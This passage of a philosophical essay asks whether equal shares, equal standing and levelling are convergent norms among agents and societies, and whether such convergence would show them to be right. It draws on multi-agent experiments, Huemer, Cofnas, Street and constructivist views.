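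Such rates may not measure a settled view. A model that has to pick one of two groups can't answer that they matter equally, so a slight habit of favouring one description may look like a judgement about worth. Fitting a curve can then magnify that habit. Suppose the utility of saving n people is 0.2 × ln(n), plus a bonus of 0.5 if they come from country A. One person from A is then worth about 12 from B. And if a model's generosity can depend on whether a prompt says "BTC" or "Bitcoin", its choices between lives may depend on wording too. The rates would be more convincing if they stayed the same when researchers reworded the questions, reversed their order and allowed a tie.

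*Utility Engineering* argues that the models' values are coherent and go beyond repeating biases in the training data. Coherence would make the rates harder to dismiss as noise, but it wouldn't show that the models had worked out these values independently, because a model can also learn coherent values from people's writing.

### An experiment that could show rediscovery

A better test needs agents that are more capable than today's Q-learners, which are very simple, but that haven't been trained on human moral writing. Today's capable models don't qualify because their training text covers nearly everything. One could try to remove morality from a language model's training text, but ideas about fairness also appear in sports reports, children's stories and instructions for cutting a cake. It would probably be easier to train agents from scratch in a simulated world where they gather resources,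 need one another's help and develop their own signals.

The reward should depend only on what an agent obtains for itself, with no bonus for equality. Agents should be able to demand any amount, rather than choose from three options that include half. The experimenters would then vary the conditions that matter in the models of bargaining and evolution. *Decoding fairness* varied none of the three conditions in the table below.

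| Condition | If equal shares are a robust convergent norm | If they depend on circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Some agents can secure 4 units alone, and others can see which | Most populations still divide 5 and 5 | Many divide about 7 and 3 |
| Agents carry visible tags that mean nothing | Terms are equal between groups as well as within them | Some populations favour one tag |
| Leaving a partner becomes expensive | Shares stay the same | Agents that cannot afford to leave get less |

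In the last row, an agent that expects 5 units from a new partner should refuse any share below 4 if moving costs 1, but accept anything above 1 if moving costs 4. If agents still divided equally when moving costs 4, the threat of leaving would explain little of that equality.

Equal standing and levelling need tests of their own. To test equal standing, experimenters could add agents that can neither help nor hurt the others, like the creatures Hume imagined, and see whether the others leave them anything. To test levelling, experimenters could let agents give up some of their own resources to stop an agent that takes from a third party. They would also need to check whether an agent still does this when the offender could never threaten it, since otherwise it may only be protecting itself.

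Galton's problem applies here as well. Populations that run the same learning rule in the same world don't provide independent evidence of convergence, however many there are, so the test should use several kinds of learner and several worlds. Some populations should also have longer memories and better planning than others, to show whether equality becomes more or less common as agents become more capable.

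Finally, populations should have unequal power from the start. If half the members gained power only after a population had settled on equal shares, the norm might survive just because nobody gains by changing alone. A split of 5 and 5 can remain an equilibrium after one side gains a fallback of 4, as it did for the blues and reds. If new populations that had never had equal power also arrived at 5 and 5, habit could not explain it.

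## Does convergence on a norm show that it is right?

If agents with no human teaching settled on equal shares in every world of this experiment, equal shares would be a convergent norm, but that would not settle whether anyone ought to divide things equally. Some philosophers would treat the agreement as evidence of a moral fact, much as separate measurements that agree are evidence of an object's length. Others think the right norms simply are the ones suitable agents would agree on. Still others would regard the agreement as a by-product of the agents' history, with no bearing on what is right.

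### The convergent morality thesis

Agreement would matter most if it extended to what agents value after long reflection. A writer on an online forum defends this possibility as the convergent morality thesis. A mind's extrapolated volition is roughly what it would want if it knew more and had thought for as long as it liked. The thesis is that the extrapolated volitions of some non-tiny fraction of possible minds would roughly match each other and ours. The writer thinks this is about 75% likely, up from 60% in a draft two years earlier, but doesn't consider the figure robust.

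The evidence on convergence comes mostly from humans. When people reflect, they often reach new views through arguments that would have persuaded their former selves, and one writer expects to move towards the views of intelligent people who have thought longer about a question. One critic replied that humans share some moral assumptions and methods of reasoning, but not necessarily enough to converge. The critic added that conformism could explain the overlap, in which case we should not expect societies that have never met to agree.

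Part of morality may also be impossible to derive by reflection. The writer imagines one society that fundamentally values paperclips and another that fundamentally values staples. Both might work out that stealing is bad, because banning it would help them make more stationery. But this kind of reasoning would never lead the first society to value staples.

Human morality may have begun as a way to make more humans, though the writer thinks it has since gone beyond this. If so, reflection could lead to three outcomes.

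| Where reflection leads | Writer's probability |
|---|---|
| Each human ends up with significantly different values | 40% |
| Many humans converge, but on values peculiar to humans | 15% |
| Humans converge on values that some alien minds would share | 45% |

The second outcome gets the lowest probability because it requires human minds to be unusually close to one another compared with other minds.

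The 45% is well below the writer's 75% confidence in the thesis. Part of the difference presumably comes from another route the writer considers, in which distant minds reach a shared aim through something like superrational cooperation. A commenter objected that minds haven't converged just because they strike a bargain, since they still want different things. The objection seems right if the question is what is good. The two societies could agree to make equal numbers of paperclips and staples while each still thought the other's product worthless.

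### Which kinds of equality could a paperclip society derive?

The example extends easily to equality, though the writer does not discuss it. Suppose the paperclip society has ten rolls of wire and two factories, one of which makes 900 paperclips from a roll and the other 600. Giving each factory five rolls produces 7,500 paperclips, while giving all ten to the better one produces 9,000. The society would reject equal shares, and the workers at the worse factory would agree, since they want paperclips too. Equal shares might still make sense between the two societies if they were about equally strong and would otherwise waste wire on fighting.

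Levelling also depends on a conflict of goals. Members who all want paperclips have no reason to resent a ruler who also wants paperclips and is good at making them. If the ruler began to use the wire for staples, they would have a reason to unite against him, provided they were strong enough together to stop him.

Equal standing is the hardest to derive. The society would value every paperclip equally, whoever made it, without giving equal weight to every member's interests. If a worn-out worker used more metal in repairs than it produced in paperclips, the society would scrap it. It could do this and still treat like cases alike, because it compares members by their output. Anyone who thinks the worker's interests matter in themselves is relying on a value that doesn't follow from the goal of making paperclips. Whether alien minds would accept equal standing thus depends largely on whether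 reflection changes what they ultimately want, and not only how they pursue it.

### Would reflection bring people together?

*Science-informed normativity* (2022), a blog post, describes two extremes of what might happen when beings restate their values in terms of a better understanding of the world. Beings with very similar values might end up far apart, because the result is sensitive to small differences at the start. Or beings with very different values might end up close together, because their values turn out to refer to aspects of the same thing. The post favours the divergent end of the range.

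In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill also doubt that most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. They are not convinced by either of two reasons to expect this, that there is already much moral agreement and that there has been moral progress.

Much of today's agreement is about things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health and wealth. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares about satisfying preferences both want to cure diseases. With much better technology, the first person might aim for undifferentiated bliss, which the second might consider hardly worth having.

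People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who set out from the same spot. After walking 10 metres each, two walkers can be at most 20 metres apart, but after 100 miles each they could be 200 miles apart. The comparison assumes that the walkers choose their directions more or less at random. Walkers climbing the same hill would get closer together, so the comparison shows how people could diverge but not that they probably would.

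Some agreement comes from pressure. In 1890, after the US government had pressed the Mormon Church hard to give up polygamy, its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* explains that a realist who relies on convergence needs reasonable people to be able to settle most moral disputes by argument. Agreement produced by a threat does not show that they can.

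People brought up with modern values will naturally see those values as progress. The causes of past progress may also not last. If societies became more egalitarian because this helped industrial economies, that reason could disappear once human labour has no economic value. Groups that suffered discrimination also won better treatment by protesting and going on strike. Chickens can't do this, and developers could design digital minds that never complain, which would leave equal standing least secure for those who most need it.

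AI advisers might correct people's mistakes of fact and reasoning. But people who start from different values and reflect in different ways could still reach different conclusions, and some might not want to act on theirs. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a very good future is more likely to come from partial agreement combined with trade and compromise. But what each party gets from a compromise depends on what it can offer, so even a very good compromise might not give everyone equal standing.

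### The spread of liberal values as evidence

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that history supports realism. He uses "liberalism" broadly, to mean recognising the moral equality of persons, respecting individual dignity and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion, so it includes equal standing. He points out that many societies have moved towards liberalism on many issues. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Slavery, once widely accepted, is now illegal in every country. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half are now.

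Huemer's argument has three premises: societies have converged on liberal values, we would expect this if those values were true and people had even a weak ability to recognise it, and other explanations fail. Biological evolution is too slow, since explicit racism became unacceptable in the United States within a few decades, and there is no reason to think that racists suddenly had fewer children. Industrialisation might explain the end of slavery, but women's suffrage, the decline of torture and the loss of glory in war would need separate explanations, and it would then be a large coincidence that all these changes fit a single ideal.

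The process Huemer describes needs only a few people at any time who are slightly less biased than their neighbours. They push their society a little closer to the truth, and the next reformers start from there. For example, John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once people had accepted tolerance of other religions, they found it easier to see that they should tolerate atheists too.

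The coincidence is less striking if the changes influenced one another. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, notes that campaigners for racial and sexual equality both appealed to rights, and that governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together. Galton's problem also applies to moral progress, then. Hopster also cites evidence that abolitionists succeeded only after wage labour offered a competitive alternative to slavery, although people had disputed the morality of slavery long before that. A realist can reply that moral insight needs favourable conditions to have an effect, but then those conditions explain much of the timing.

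Huemer thinks that people need moral insight to extend their concern to outsiders, because logic alone does not show that outsiders are relevantly similar. Hopster answers that people dislike being inconsistent. Someone who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat will feel pressure to find a relevant difference between the two or change their mind about one of them. This pressure can widen people's concern without any perception of moral facts. But as Hopster acknowledges, it can also narrow their concern, since the meat-eater could become consistent by no longer objecting to dog fighting.

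*A debunking explanation for moral progress* (Cofnas, 2019) tries to explain the whole trend at once. Most people dislike being abused, so majorities demand better treatment when they are strong enough to get it. One group's success encourages others, and people who live in safer societies become more sensitive to suffering. Cofnas sees the same motive in foragers who join forces against a bully.

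His explanation fits the limits of the trend well. American colonists demanded equality with the British while keeping slaves. In 2017, 57% of likely US voters thought their government spent too much on foreign aid, which took less than 1% of the federal budget, and only 6% thought it spent too little. People who had discovered that all persons are equal would have less reason to exclude foreigners than people seeking better terms for themselves.

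Huemer can reply that reformers usually stop short of the full truth, and that favouring compatriots is at least milder than conquering foreigners. Since both sides can explain the main facts, Cofnas concludes that convergence alone supports neither realism nor its rivals.

### Would people agree even if the norm were wrong?

Agreement is evidence that a norm is right only if people would have been less likely to agree had the norm been wrong. Suppose you initially think there is a 50% chance that equal standing is right. If widespread agreement is 90% likely when the norm is right and 30% likely when it is wrong, learning of the agreement should raise your confidence to 75%. If agreement is 90% likely in both cases, your confidence should stay at 50%.

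A norm that spreads because it is useful does not easily pass this test. In Alexander and Skyrms's grid model, equal division spread because players copied neighbours who had earned more. Nothing in that process depended on whether equal division is right. People likewise have a reason to band together against a bully whether or not domination is wrong.

Societies can also agree on unequal norms because those norms are useful. Deference to superiors appeared more often than fair division in Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse's records, so if agreement alone showed that a norm was right, deference would have a better claim to being right than fair division.

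The test is hard to apply if basic moral truths, like those of mathematics, could not have been otherwise, as many philosophers think. It is then unclear what would have happened "if slavery had been right". Cofnas therefore asks instead whether we need to assume that a moral belief is true to explain why people hold it.

Another solution is to treat the probabilities as a measure of our own uncertainty, which we can have even about mathematics. If ten students separately multiply two long numbers and get the same answer, they are probably right, because ten separate mistakes would rarely match. But if they all used the same faulty calculator, their agreement would not be evidence that the answer is right. Similarly, when people agree on a norm because it benefits each of them, their shared interest may lead them to agree whether or not the norm is right.

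By this test, people's agreement is stronger evidence when it goes against their interests. Concern for animals is therefore better evidence for realism than a majority's demand for its own rights. But empathy could explain this concern, and Cofnas argues that natural selection gave us empathy for reasons unrelated to moral truth. The concern also hasn't changed behaviour much, since humans slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, according to Moorhouse and MacAskill.

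### What natural selection implies

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, raises a similar problem for nearly everything people value. Her first premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on our values. People across cultures think they have reason to stay alive, help their children and return favours. Creatures that saw an action's danger as a reason to do it would have died early and left few descendants. Street accepts that culture and rational reflection have shaped our values too.

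A moral realist has to explain how natural selection's influence on our values relates to the moral truth. If there is no relation, selection has pushed our values in directions that have nothing to do with the truth, and most of them are probably wrong. If there is a relation, it must be that our ancestors left more descendants because they could recognise moral truths. Street rejects this as bad science, because we can explain the same values without it. Seeing a leopard helped an ancestor survive because the leopard was there, whereas feeling bound to return a favour helped because others then kept doing favours, whether or not anyone ought to return them.

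Some realists defend the idea that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to this idea fail. *Scientific Unity in Street's Darwinian Dilemma* points out that realists can explain our attitudes about morality and about knowledge in the same way, while some of their opponents need separate explanations. This would be an advantage if the two cases were alike, but it is hard to see how the rightness of returning favours could affect survival directly, as leopards do.

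Another reply is that evolutionary debunking works only if it leads to scepticism about everything. *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, which responds to Street's critics, attributes this argument to the philosopher Katia Vavova. If we couldn't rely on any faculty that selection has shaped, we couldn't rely on our senses or our reasoning, which we used to discover evolution.

Huemer accepts much of the evolutionary story and uses it to argue for equality. Selection explains very well why people favour their relatives and their own group, which is a reason to distrust those preferences. The idea that all persons are moral equals goes against them, so it looks more like a product of reflection. This argument supports equal standing much better than equal shares or levelling, since even selfish agents can arrive at the latter two. But people who reflect have to start from values they already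 hold, and Street's first premise applies to those values too.

Sinclair's *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology* distinguishes optimists, who think that an evolutionary account vindicates morality, from pessimists, who think it undermines morality. Street is a pessimist only about morality as realists understand it. Her argument is meant to show that if moral truths don't depend on our attitudes, we have little reason to think that we know them. Even if it succeeds, it doesn't show that equality is wrong or that anyone should stop valuing it.

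### If agreement is what makes a norm right

Constructivists reply that moral truths do depend on our attitudes. Street describes one such view, on which you have a reason to do something if you would judge that you did after adjusting your principles and particular judgements until they fit together (reflective equilibrium). You can be wrong about your reasons now, because your present judgement might not survive this process. But there is no further truth that could make the resulting judgements wrong as a whole. On this view, it does not matter that selection shaped the values you started with, because the truth about your reasons depends on those values.

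Constructivists also avoid the test of whether people would have agreed even if the norm were wrong, because they don't treat agreement as a sign of something else. English speakers' agreement to call a certain animal a dog makes "dog" the right word, so we don't ask whether they have discovered the animal's real name. A contractualist can similarly say that terms are right because free and equal people would accept them.

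However, not every kind of agreement would make a norm right. Players who copy a successful neighbour have not reflected on the norm they adopt. The members of Critch's imagined population do reflect, but they are trying to predict the most common answer. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* warns that being "Schelling-good" is not the same as being good. Contractualists specify more suitable conditions, but these already assume equal standing, so agreement under them could support equal shares but not equal standing itself.

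A constructivist could instead start from self-interest. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, argues that Cofnas's debunking explanation has a gap. If the right terms are the ones that rational, self-interested people would accept, then such people may be moving towards what is right as they pursue their interests, and Cofnas's historical account would not count against liberal values. But self-interested parties with unequal power accept unequal terms, and on this view those terms would be right.

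Whether different minds converge matters more to constructivists than to realists. A realist can believe that equality is right even if no other species ever accepts it. But if a person's reasons depend on their own reflective judgements, a mind that had reflected fully and still wanted only paperclips might have no reason to treat humans as equals. Humans who value equal standing would still have good reason to oppose it, but they couldn't say that it had made a mistake.
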